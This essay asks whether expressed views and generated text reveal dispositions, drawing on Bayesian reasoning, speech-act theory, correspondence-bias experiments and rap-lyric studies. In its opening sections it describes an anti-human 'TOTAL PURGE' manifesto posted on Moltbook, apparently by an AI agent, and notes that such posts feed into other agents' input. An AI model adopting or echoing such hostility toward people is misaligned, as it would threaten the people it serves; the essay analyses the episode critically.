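# Whether expressed views and generated text are evidence of dispositions

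## How a text can be evidence of a disposition

People use texts as evidence of what their writers believe or would do. Detectives read suspects' notebooks, and juries hear defendants' messages. Since the early 2020s, engineers have drawn much the same kind of inference from the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These inferences are often sound, but they also fail in regular ways, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have learned a good deal about when to expect them to fail.

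### Two calls for the end of humanity

In January 1991, Les Knight, an environmental campaigner in Portland, Oregon, published the first issue of *These EXIT Times*, the newsletter of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Its slogan was "May we live long and die out". Knight asked his readers to have no more children, so that humans would gradually disappear and other species could recover.

At the end of January 2026, an account named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" on Moltbook, a days-old web forum for AI agents. These agents are language models fitted with software that lets them post, browse and carry out tasks without a person typing each instruction. Press reports such as The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quote parts of the manifesto, including its claim that humans are "made of rot and greed". Its four articles run from "The Human Plague" to "The World of Steel". The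 technology site nextpit described the post as a plan for "total human extinction" and noted that another agent had mocked its "edgy teenager energy".

A reader can learn far more about the author from Knight's newsletter than from the manifesto, even though the manifesto's wording is more frightening. Most of what the reader learns from the newsletter is reassuring. Explaining this difference requires specifying what the reader wants to infer and how much each text helps.

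### Belief, intention and disposition

Philosophers use "belief" for the ordinary attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). An intention is a commitment to do something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes from a very strong desire. Bratman's (1987) influential theory treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. A person can have an intention before taking any step to carry it out. For example, she may intend to review a book that she has not yet opened.

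A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The standard example is a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck and is fragile even if it never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

People's beliefs, statements and dispositions often don't match. Knight believes that the Earth would be better off without humans but shows no sign of intending to kill anyone. In an example from the literature on belief, a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had good reason not to say so. A man may be disposed to hit anyone who insults him without having stated, or even formed, an opinion about violence.

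Behaviour can hide a disposition or suggest one that does not exist. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, but most philosophers would still call it fragile and say that the packing *masks* the disposition. David Lewis gave the opposite example, a styrofoam dish that *mimics* fragility. Striking it does not break it, but someone nearby hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears the sound. A violent man in a locked cell is like the packed glass, and so is a language model whose operator filters out its worst answers. A pupil who argues for a cause because the teacher told him to is more like the dish. The essay *On Dispositional Masks* points out that what actually happens cannot by itself show whether something is masking a disposition.

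Some philosophers reject this description of the packed glass and hold that the glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, keeping only the disposition to break when struck *without packing*. People who interpret texts can borrow the habit of specifying the circumstances. "This model produces threats when a user asks it to play a villain" is much easier to test than "This model is hostile", and much less alarming.

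Talking about dispositions has a further advantage when the author is a machine, because it avoids the question of whether language models have beliefs. The answer depends partly on what a belief is. If it is a representation stored in the mind, answering requires knowing what goes on inside the model; if it is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, it may not. Researchers can find out what a model does in given circumstances without settling this, just as they can call a glass fragile without a theory of belief.

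### How much a text proves

A text is evidence for a disposition if an author who has the disposition is more likely to produce it than an author who lacks it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an author with the disposition would produce the text, divided by the probability that an author without it would. A ratio of 1 means that the text is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts against the disposition. The Royal Society's *The Use of Statistics in Legal Proceedings*, a primer for courts, expresses probative value (how far an item of evidence makes a disputed fact more or less likely) in the same way.

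The ratio is only half of the calculation. The other half is the base rate, meaning how common the disposition is in the relevant group before anyone looks at the text. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out, joins the two:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

P(D | T) / P(not-D | T) = [P(T | D) / P(T | not-D)] × [P(D) / P(not-D)]

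Odds are another way of writing a probability: one chance in ten is odds of 1 to 9.

How strongly a text indicates its writer's views depends heavily on the circumstances of writing, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example uses a belief, but the same arithmetic works for a disposition. Suppose that one writer in ten holds a certain extreme view. Of those who hold it, 30 percent would freely choose to write an essay in its favour, compared with 2 percent of those who do not, perhaps for a dare or to annoy someone. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. Prior odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 15 to 9, and the probability that the essayist holds the view rises from 10 percent to about 62 percent.

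Now let a teacher assign the essay to everybody. Almost everybody complies: 98 percent of those who hold the view, and 95 percent of those who do not. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, and the probability stays at about 10 percent. The two essays may be identical word for word. Counted out over a thousand writers, the example looks like this:

| What the writer does | Among 100 who hold the view | Among 900 who do not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that this writer holds the view |
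|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely writes the essay | 30 | 18 | 15 | about 62% |
| Writes the assigned essay | 98 | 855 | 1.03 | about 10% |
| Refuses the assigned essay | 2 | 45 | 0.4 | about 4% |

In the last row, a refusal changes the odds much more than compliance does. When nearly everyone complies with a request, we learn almost nothing about a person from their compliance.

The probability that an essayist holds the view depends partly on how common the view is. Only 2 percent of people without the view would freely write the essay, and people can easily infer from this, wrongly, that the essayist is 98 percent likely to hold it. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, blood from a crime scene matches a defendant, and 5 percent of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the defendant had a 1 percent chance of being the source before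 the test, the match raises it to about 17 percent, not 95. Similarly, if only one writer in a thousand held the extreme view, and those who held it were 15 times as likely as others to write the essay freely, someone who freely wrote it would have about a 1.5 percent chance of holding the view.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss evidence because the resulting probability is small. If blood from a crime scene would match 500 people in a town of 10,000, a defence lawyer may point out that his client is only one of those 500. But the test has still narrowed the possible sources from 10,000 people to 500. Similarly, a text that makes a remote possibility slightly less remote can still be a good reason to look further, especially when the possible harm is grave.

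Multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten essays is valid only if the essays are independent of one another, given what the author is really like. Ten essays written for the same demanding teacher are not independent. Duplicated text is an extreme case, because a thousand copies of a slogan are hardly better evidence than one. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found that about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated viral templates.

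Legal probabilism, the programme of analysing trials in these terms, remains a minority position among legal scholars. One objection is that people often have to guess the numbers, and this applies at least as strongly to manifestos. The formula is still useful because applying it involves considering how likely the words would have been if the author had no such disposition, which is the question readers most often skip.

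### How a language model produces text

Whether a language model's text is evidence of a disposition depends on how the model comes to produce text. A developer first trains it on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. At that stage it can continue almost any kind of document, such as a sermon or a ransom note. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it answers as a helpful assistant.

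The model receives a prompt, which is the text it responds to. Before the prompt there is usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service and which the user may never see. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce a mild answer one time and a strange one another time.

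On Moltbook, agents' standing instructions were kept in configuration files with names such as SOUL.md. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the platform, reports that people wrote these files to specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If the owner of "evil" had described a villain in that file, the agent was close to following instructions when it wrote the manifesto. Even without such an instruction, the training data contain many stories about machines that turn on their makers. For this reason, Tech Brew (2026) argued within days of the launch that any version of Moltbook would probably have included a manifesto for destroying all humans. The text was likely with or without a hostile disposition, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is not far above 1.

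Because models sample their output at random, a startling post is even weaker evidence of a disposition when many agents post and people share screenshots of only the most startling results. Li counted nearly 43,000 posts a day on Moltbook by the end of January. If ordinary agents wrote something murderous once in 10,000 posts, the forum would have produced about four such posts a day.

### Testimony, sample and trace

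So far we have treated a text as *testimony*, evidence through what it says about its author, as when Knight writes that he wants humanity to die out. A text can also be a *sample*, an instance of the behaviour in question, or a *trace*, a by-product that reveals knowledge or planning whether or not the author meant to reveal it.

Suppose Alice, who is on trial for murder, had written threatening letters to the victim. As testimony, the letters state what she meant to do, though she may have been bluffing. They are also a sample of her threatening people, even if she was bluffing. If one letter mentioned which window of the victim's house did not lock, it would also be a trace of her knowledge of the house, and the police might find that detail more useful than the rest of the letters.

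For language models, the generated text itself is often what matters. A model that writes propaganda on request has shown a disposition to do so, whatever it "believes", and that disposition is what matters to someone worried about propaganda. *When Agents Talk* similarly argues that the attacks it documents on Moltbook have consequences whether they came from an autonomous agent or from a person operating through one.

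A sample shows behaviour only in the circumstances in which it arose, and when outputs are sampled randomly, a single one may be rare. It also shows only one kind of behaviour. Writing about extermination is a sample of writing, so to infer a disposition to exterminate, the reader has to rely on testimony or find traces of something more than words.

Traces also need careful reading. Knight's newsletter includes an estimate that more than 260,000 people would have to die of a disease every day just to keep the world's population steady. Knight uses the figure to explain why epidemics do not serve his cause, and adds that suffering and death can only do harm. Out of context, the figure could be mistaken for part of a plan to cause those deaths.

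### The argument from testimony in four steps

When a reader takes a text as testimony and ends with a prediction about conduct, the reasoning has this form:

1. *Origin.* The content of the text comes from this author or system.
2. *Endorsement.* The author puts it forward as the author's own view.
3. *Accuracy.* The stated view matches the author's actual state.
4. *Conduct.* That state shows in what the author does.

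Therefore the author is disposed to act as the text would suggest.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A forged letter is worthless as testimony even if it happens to describe what its supposed author thinks. Endorsement fails in fiction and assigned advocacy, even if the novelist privately agrees with the villain. Accuracy fails when a writer lies, as a Muscovite who loathed the purges might well have done by signing a declaration praising them, or when he is mistaken about himself. Conduct can fail because a belief produces action only together with other beliefs and desires. Someone who is sure it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and thinks it will keep her dry, but leaves it at home if she enjoys getting wet.

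Small doubts about each step also add up. If a reader is 80 percent confident of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). If any step fails, the author may still have the disposition, but the testimony does not show it.

Knight's newsletter does well on the first three steps. The issue carries his name and his copyright notice. He presents the view as his own, and he answers the question of whether he is really serious by saying that he and his fellow volunteers are "really vehement". As for accuracy, he has expressed the view for decades, longer than most people would keep up a joke. The Blaze's *Climate activist calls for the extinction of the human race* (2020) quotes an essay in which he said he had reached the conclusion fifty years earlier, and he was still explaining it at 75 in Willamette Week's *Portland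 Man Atop Voluntary Human Extinction Group Explains His Philosophy* (2022).

At the fourth step, what we can predict depends on the content of the view. Knight says he has had a vasectomy, as one would expect of a man who held this view and acted on it, but the newsletter contains no other evidence of it. He also prints a disclaimer against involuntary extinction, which by itself is only weak evidence against violent plans, since a man who had them might print one too. His argument that killing is both useless and immoral is stronger evidence, as is the full page he spends urging men to take over responsibility for contraception. Someone who takes the text at face value should predict that Knight will have no children and will publish more newsletters.

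Even so, a careless reader could use Knight's own pages as evidence against him. The issue includes a joke scale of ecological conviction, which readers are meant to go down until they disagree and then move back up one step. Near the bottom is the sentence "A painless extermination is needed." Knight wrote that sentence, or at least printed it, but he did not assert it.

It is unclear whether an AI agent wrote the manifesto, which is the first thing to establish. Investigators cited by Li found that outsiders could access Moltbook's database and post as any agent. Li then tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish people from machines. The agent software activates each agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 percent posted irregularly and 15.3 percent regularly. The first account to post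 anti-human material fell between these two groups. After a 44-hour shutdown, when agents had to be authenticated again, the share of anti-human posts dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 percent, and Li concluded that people had been responsible for them.

That may be right, but the drop alone does not establish it, since a joke can also lose its novelty within days. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent about whether the regular agents resumed automatically or had to wait for their owners to log them in again. It is therefore still unclear where the anti-human posts came from, and so whether there is any machine testimony to assess.

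In *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, the campaign group PauseAI treats the episode as a warning. It grants that people may have engineered some of the posts, but argues that most seemed authentic and that the platform's scale marked a milestone. This does not work as an argument from testimony, because the authenticity of most posts is little evidence about the few that made the news. It is stronger as a point about samples. Whoever was behind "evil", the forum carried a call for human extinction to a large audience of agents whose software feeds them other accounts' posts as input. Researchers can test how the agents respond to such input without knowing who wrote it.

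## Asserting a view, arguing for it and performing it

Les Knight wrote "A painless extermination is needed" on a joke scale. If he had written it to a friend who asked him what ought to happen, he would have been stating his opinion, or at least claiming to hold it. The difference is endorsement, the second step in the argument from testimony. Novelists, satirists, lawyers and debaters often write things they do not present as their own views, and experiments since the 1960s suggest that readers draw conclusions about the writers anyway.

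### Content, force and the implied author

Philosophers of language separate what a sentence states from what somebody does by uttering it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin pointed out that people use sentences to promise, warn, bet and christen ships as well as to describe things. John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), distinguished the content of an utterance from its force, the kind of act the speaker performs with it. "You will be gone by Friday" can be a prediction, an order or a threat, depending on who says it to whom.

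Assertion is the act that matters most for endorsement. On Searle's account, anyone who asserts something commits himself to its truth and expresses a belief in it, whether or not he has that belief. A liar therefore endorses what he says, and his testimony fails only at the next step, accuracy. Searle argued in "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975) that a novelist, by contrast, only pretends to make assertions, under conventions she shares with her readers and without meaning to deceive anyone.

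A rough test of whether someone is asserting a view is to imagine them adding "though I don't believe a word of it". In a sincere letter to a newspaper, this would contradict the rest of the letter. A debater could say it to a friend afterwards without taking back anything she did in the debate, even if she privately agrees with the side she argued.

Sometimes a writer puts forward a different view from the one the words state. Paul Grice explained how this works in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to cooperate with them, so when a remark is blatantly false or irrelevant, they look for something else the speaker could have meant. A man whose friend has just betrayed him calls the traitor "a fine friend", and everyone present understands that he means the opposite. He relies on his listeners to work this out, so "I was only joking" is partly a claim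 about what the audience could have recognised at the time, which other people can check.

A long text can have several layers between the writer and the words. The critic Wayne Booth, in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), introduced the *implied author*, the figure whose values a reader infers from the whole work, including what it leaves out and which characters end badly. Booth distinguished this figure from both the living writer and the narrator, and he called a narrator unreliable when the narrator's words or actions conflict with the implied author's values. A character's speech is a further layer, below the narrator's. Identifying the implied author can settle what the book endorses but not what the writer is like, because a person can write a humane book and treat his family cruelly.

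### From a murderous narrator to a monstrous thesis

Humbert Humbert, who narrates Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), abuses a child for years, murders a rival and describes both in beautiful prose, much of it in his own defence. The book would be a confession if it were Nabokov's testimony. But Humbert also lets slip that the girl cries at night once she thinks he is asleep. He has no reason to include this detail, which ruins his story of a love affair, but Booth's implied author does. Nabokov wrote in an afterword that he disagreed with Humbert about many things besides young girls. This is an ordinary assertion, and it counts as testimony about Nabokov in a way that Humbert's narration does not.

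Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" (1729) first appeared in Dublin as an anonymous pamphlet on poverty, a familiar kind of publication, so its form didn't mark it as satire. Its speaker proposes in a reasonable tone that the Irish poor sell their one-year-old children as food for the rich. The proposal is too appalling for a public-spirited pamphleteer to mean, so readers look for another point, as Grice would expect, and find hints of it. The speaker says landlords have the best claim to the children, since they have "already devoured most of the parents". Later he dismisses other remedies, including taxing absentee landlords and buying Irish goods. Swift himself had urged people to buy Irish goods in a 1720 pamphlet. "A Modest Proposal" does convey a view that Swift endorsed, but a literal reading attributes the opposite view to him.

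Swift could rely on readers to recognise the irony in "A Modest Proposal" because hardly anyone favours eating children. But when someone praises a massacre "ironically" on a forum where some members praise massacres in earnest, readers cannot rule out the literal meaning.

A defence lawyer's brief contains both her own assertions and arguments she makes for her client. When she cites a precedent, she vouches for its existence, and a court can punish her for inventing it. When she writes that her client acted in self-defence, she is presenting his case. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client is not an endorsement of his views, and a lawyer may not tell the court her personal opinion of his guilt or innocence. The brief is not testimony about that opinion, even if she holds a strong one.

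Debaters argue assigned sides even though they represent no client. The Catholic Church long had an official, the Promoter of the Faith, popularly called the devil's advocate, whose job was to raise objections to candidates for sainthood. He might revere the candidate he was arguing against, but everyone involved knew that his office required him to object. Someone who waits until an argument has gone badly to say he was playing devil's advocate has given the others no such notice.

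It is harder to tell whether philosophers believe what they argue for, because they routinely argue both to assert a conclusion and to find out what follows from a premise. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that it would be better if humanity died out. He tells his readers that he is serious and believes his conclusions, so he endorses them as plainly as Knight does. It is less clear whether Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva endorsed theirs. In 2012 they argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that killing a newborn should be permissible in every case where abortion is. After receiving death threats, they wrote in an open letter that they had intended the article as an exercise in logic for other bioethicists, of the form "if X, then Y", and had never meant to suggest a change in the law.

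Readers can safely attribute to Giubilini and Minerva the claim that if abortion is permissible, so is killing newborns. An opponent of abortion can accept the same claim and use it as an argument against abortion. Giubilini and Minerva treated abortion as permissible, so readers need to infer only a little more to attribute the conclusion to them as well. Readers would have to infer much more to suppose that they want anyone to kill newborns, and the people who threatened them seem to have made that inference without noticing.

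### What the choice of subject reveals

Nabokov chose to write about Humbert, so a suspicious reader can accept the points above about force and narrators and still ask why Nabokov wanted to spend years on this subject. The objection has some weight, because a writer's choice of subject can be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people who hold the view choose such a subject, compared with other writers in the same genre.

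Suppose that one thriller writer in a hundred sympathises with terrorism. Suppose also that 60 percent of sympathisers write at least one book narrated by a terrorist, and that 40 percent of other thriller writers do too, because such books sell. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so having written such a book raises the probability that a writer is a sympathiser from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

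The objection feels stronger than this because readers compare the thriller writer with people in general, hardly any of whom would spend three years imagining how a terrorist thinks. But hardly any of them would spend three years imagining a bank robbery either, so she is unusual mostly because she writes thrillers.

A choice is more informative when the writer was free to make it and most colleagues choose differently. In England, the "cab-rank rule" generally obliges barristers to accept suitable cases whatever they think of the client, so representing a fascist is very weak evidence that a barrister is one. A lawyer who has represented one political movement for free for twenty years, and turned away its opponents, has revealed a good deal about her views, though her list of clients is better evidence than anything in her briefs. Philosophers choose their own theses, but journals are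 unlikely to publish another argument that murder is wrong, so even a philosopher with ordinary opinions has a reason to defend a startling one. A grievance that recurs in a novelist's westerns, romances and cookery columns is evidence of the novelist's own views, because no genre's conventions explain it.

### How readers judge assigned essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested how far readers take into account that a writer was assigned a position. They gave 51 Duke University students an exam answer of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The exam question, printed above it, told the answer's author to defend Castro, to criticise him, or to do either. The Duke students then answered a ten-item questionnaire as they thought the author honestly would. Total scores could range from 10, most hostile to Castro,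 to 70, most favourable. In a second experiment, with 97 students and several extra conditions, the text was an opening speech for a debate, and either the debater or the team's adviser had chosen the side.

| Mean attitude attributed to the author | Author chose the side | Someone else assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer for Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 |
| Exam answer against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 |
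| *Gap* | *42.24* | *21.23* |
| Debate speech for Castro | 57.67 | 41.33 |
| Debate speech against Castro | 22.89 | 23.74 |
| *Gap* | *34.78* | *17.59* |

In both experiments, the assignment only halved the gap between the two authors' scores. Readers who treated it as a complete explanation would have given both assigned authors the same score. The students had noticed the assignment, since those who read an assigned speech for Castro in the debate experiment rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

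The students' scores for the assigned defence of Castro also varied much more than their scores for any other text, apparently because some students treated the essay as evidence of the writer's views and others almost entirely dismissed it. The average of 44.10 therefore poorly describes what a typical student concluded.

In the second experiment, some students read a speech that hedged between the two sides. They rated the debater as more favourable to Castro if he had been told to attack Castro (about 40) than if he had been told to defend him (33). The difference is in the right direction, since departing from an instruction usually reveals more than following it. But Jones and Harris thought the students had not gone far enough, because they rated a debater who hedged when told to attack Castro as no more favourable to him than one who defended him as instructed.

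One possible explanation is that a fluent speech shows familiarity with the arguments, and so perhaps some sympathy for them. In a third experiment, 125 male students heard taped speeches on racial segregation from a speaker who had been free to use a list of ready-made arguments. On a scale from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against), listeners rated a northern speaker's views at 59.73 when he had been told to argue for segregation and 89.50 when he had been told to argue against it. They gave almost the same rating, 90.06, when he had chosen to argue against it, because they already expected a northerner to oppose segregation.

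Jones and Harris expected the effect to disappear if someone simply read out a speech under strong constraint. Gilbert and Jones (1986) tested something close to this by having observers put political questions to another person and signal which prepared answer, liberal or conservative, he should read aloud. Although the observers had dictated the answers themselves, they still judged a person who read mostly liberal answers to be more liberal than one who read mostly conservative ones.

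Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines it as inferring someone's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Bauman and Skitka (2010) found it in a majority of American adults, across demographic groups, so it is not limited to psychology students.

### When the inference is reasonable

The definition depends on the words "entirely explain", and some psychologists deny that an assignment entirely explains an essay. If some people refuse the assignment, and those who refuse mostly object to the view, those who comply are on average slightly more sympathetic to it than everyone else. Morris and Larrick (1995) worked through this argument mathematically and repeated the Castro experiment. They also asked readers to estimate, for example, how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write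 the essay if told to. On average, readers expected about 85 percent of people to comply, and the attitudes they attributed to the author were consistent with their own estimates.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, extend the argument to attitudes and pressures that come in degrees. In their model, the probability *a* that a person writes the essay depends on the pressure of the situation, *s*, and the person's own inclination, *d*:

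log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

With no pressure, *s* is 0 and a neutral person writes in favour of Castro half the time. In the model, *s* is 2 for an assignment, so a neutral person complies 88 percent of the time, and inclinations vary around neutral with a standard deviation of 2.5. A supporter one standard deviation from neutral then complies 99 percent of the time, and an equally strong opponent 38 percent. The likelihood ratio between these two people is therefore about 2.6 for an assigned essay, compared with about 12 for an essay on a freely chosen side. An ideal reasoner who accepts these figures draws a strong conclusion from the free essay and a weaker one from the assigned essay, as the Duke students did. The weaker conclusion nearly disappears only when more than about 98 percent of people comply.

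Real compliance can be well below that. Walker and colleagues note that when Sherman (1980) told university students to write in support of a controversial school policy, only about 67 percent did. They also cite an experiment by Quattrone (1982) that reversed the usual question and found that readers who already knew an author's opinion overestimated the pressure on him. A general habit of explaining behaviour by character cannot account for this, but a reader who is unsure how much to attribute to opinion and how much to pressure could overestimate either one.

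The argument shows that inferring something from an assigned essay is reasonable, but Bayes' rule also limits how much. If a fraction *c* of all writers comply, the probability that a complier holds the view is at most the base rate divided by *c*. Suppose one student in ten supports Castro. With 85 percent compliance, an assigned defence of Castro can raise the probability that its writer supports him from 10 percent to at most 11.8 percent. With Sherman's 67 percent, the limit is 15 percent. The probability reaches these limits only if everyone who refuses opposes Castro. If some students refuse because they are busy, the essay is less informative.

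Some students probably exceeded this limit. In the debate experiment, the students' own opinions had a standard deviation of about nine points. If the debater came from a similar population whose opinions roughly followed a bell curve, 67 percent compliance would justify a gap of at most about ten points between the two assigned speeches. The actual gap was 17.59 points. Walker and colleagues assume that opinions vary much more widely, which would permit a larger gap. They aim to reproduce the pattern of the results without fitting the size of the effects.

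Inferring a writer's views from an assigned text is harder still to defend when the writer had no chance to refuse. In the Gilbert and Jones experiment, observers told people which answers to give and then heard them give those answers. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* describes three studies in which people had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour. The bias persisted even where avoiding it took only simple subtraction, and it extended to inanimate objects, which cannot choose whether to comply. People seem to have a sensible habit of learning from what others agree to do, and to keep applying it when nobody agreed to anything. For any assigned text, including one that a language model writes in a role, it helps to find out how many authors would have refused the assignment.

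### The same lyrics under different labels

In the Castro experiments, readers knew what kind of text they had. When readers have to work that out themselves, a label can change their answer. Carrie Fried (1996, 1999) gave people violent lyrics from a folk song and told some that the lyrics came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. The 1999 experiment used "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the Kingston Trio whose narrator shoots a deputy because he is "feelin' kind of mean". In both studies, readers reacted more negatively to the "rap" lyrics.

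Fried had recruited people in places like shopping malls and coffee houses in one southwestern American city, during a decade of political controversy over rap. In *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016) repeated the experiment online with participants from across the United States, then varied it twice. Readers rated their agreement with 14 statements about the lyrics on nine-point scales. The effect sizes below are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader from the rap group would give a higher rating than one from the country group about 60 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean no effect.

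| Experiment | Participants | Lyrics | Overall negative reaction | Taken as literal | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 0.37 | 0.36 | not significant |
| 2 | 244 | "A Boy Named Sue" (Johnny Cash) | 0.32 | 0.35 | not significant |
| 3 | 325 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 0.31 | not significant | 0.36 |

The third experiment added a group that saw no label. These readers reacted almost exactly as the country group did (4.06 and 4.10, against 4.72 for rap), so the difference between the labels came from "rap" making people more negative rather than "country" reassuring them. Telling readers that the songwriter was black or white made no significant difference.

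The "taken as literal" column is the important one for endorsement, because it shows whether readers thought the lyrics came from real experience or were made up. The rap label affected this judgment in two of the three experiments, but not in the largest, which reused the first experiment's lyrics. The evidence that a rap label makes people think worse of a song is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them read the song as autobiography.

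*Imagining violent criminals* (Dunbar and Kubrin, 2018) added a heavy metal label and asked about the songwriter himself. Readers judged the supposed rapper more harshly than the supposed author of identical lyrics labelled metal or country. Metal also has a reputation for violence, so such a reputation alone would not explain the difference. The songwriter's race made no difference to readers' judgements when a photograph showed it. Among readers who saw no photograph, however, those who imagined a black songwriter judged him more harshly than those who imagined a white one.

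Readers would be right to take the label "rap" into account if rappers described their own crimes more often than country singers do. Scholars of the genre stress that violence in rap lyrics is often exaggeration, metaphor or boasting about skill. Dunbar and Kubrin quote the rapper Killer Mike, who says he has the name because he kills microphones. But none of these experiments measured how often violent lyrics in each genre are true, so they cannot show how far readers' suspicions are wrong. They do show that two people who wrote the same words could make different impressions on a jury, which matters because American prosecutors use defendants' rap lyrics as evidence.

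Fischoff (1999) tested how rap lyrics affect people's judgments of the person who wrote them. He described an 18-year-old athlete with good grades and told some participants that the young man was accused of murder. Some also read violent and sexually explicit rap lyrics that the young man had written. The lyrics made people think him more capable of murder, and they damaged his image more than the murder charge did.

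Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, adapted this experiment by taking the lyrics from the young person's favourite song and, for some participants, describing a young woman instead of a young man. The lyrics still counted against the fan, who had not written them. In a sample of 300, the average rating of a male fan's capacity for murder, on a six-point scale, rose from 2.37 to 3.24 with the lyrics alone and to 3.21 with the accusation alone. Putter told Dolan (2026), in *People judge rap music fans as more capable of murder*, that the lyrics seemed to carry more weight than the accusation. She based this on participants' explanations of their ratings. The ratings give it less support, since the accusation raised a female fan's score to 3.81 and the lyrics raised it only to 3.27.

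In a second experiment, with 504 people, Putter and colleagues labelled the same lyrics as rap, heavy metal, pop or electronic dance music, or gave them no label. This time, Dolan reports, the label had no significant effect on how dangerous the fan seemed. However, 86 percent of participants took the lyrics for rap whatever the label, which makes these lyrics a poor test of labels. Dunbar and colleagues had chosen more ambiguous words. When they showed the Johnny Cash verse to 35 people without a label, 20 percent thought it was rap and 34 percent country. The conflicting 2026 result therefore does little to undermine the earlier experiments. Participants' own attitudes to rap did predict their ratings in the 2026 study, and those who thought better of the genre rated the fan as less capable of murder.

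## Extreme opinions and violent acts

Participants in the rap experiments guessed a young person's capacity for murder from song lyrics. Someone who writes sincerely, under her own name, that violence is justified gives readers much more evidence. The first three steps of the argument from testimony then hold, and only the last step, to conduct, is in doubt. Psychologists have studied that step since the 1930s, mostly with peaceful behaviour such as voting and using contraception. Terrorism researchers and the US Secret Service have studied it in people who kill.

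### Attitudes and ordinary behaviour

In psychology, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Allan Wicker reviewed the research in 1969 and concluded that people's attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to their actions than closely related. Later reviews found a stronger link. Stephen Kraus (1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín (2006) found an average of about 0.5, and the link was stronger when attitudes were stable and easy to recall. If enthusiasm for recycling and actual recycling both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.38 means that someone more enthusiastic than average has about a 62 percent chance of recycling more than average.

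In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained much of the variation between studies by arguing that an attitude predicts an act well when both concern the same action, target, setting and time. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) tested this by asking women about contraception and finding out two years later whether they had used the pill. Use of the pill had a correlation of only 0.08 with the women's attitudes to birth control in general, but 0.57 with their attitudes to using the pill during those two years.

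"Society deserves to burn" is a general statement, like an opinion about birth control. A statement about shooting people at a particular school this spring is much closer to the specific question that predicted what the women did. General attitudes are still useful for predicting a broad range of behaviour taken together. Les Knight's views, for example, predict decades of newsletters reasonably well, but not what he will do on a given day.

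### Two pyramids

After the attacks of September 2001, many officials and scholars described radicalisation as a staircase or conveyor belt from extreme ideas to terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, object that these accounts have little to say about the crucial step from belief to action. They replace the single path with two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action:

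| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law by attacking civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

Everyone has a place in each pyramid, and people can skip levels in both. A person may think bombing civilians is justified without ever attending a march.

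McCauley and Moskalenko use opinion polls to estimate how often radical opinions lead to action. At least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps a few hundred people who have taken part in jihadist action. They conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because nobody tracked what those 50,000 adults did.

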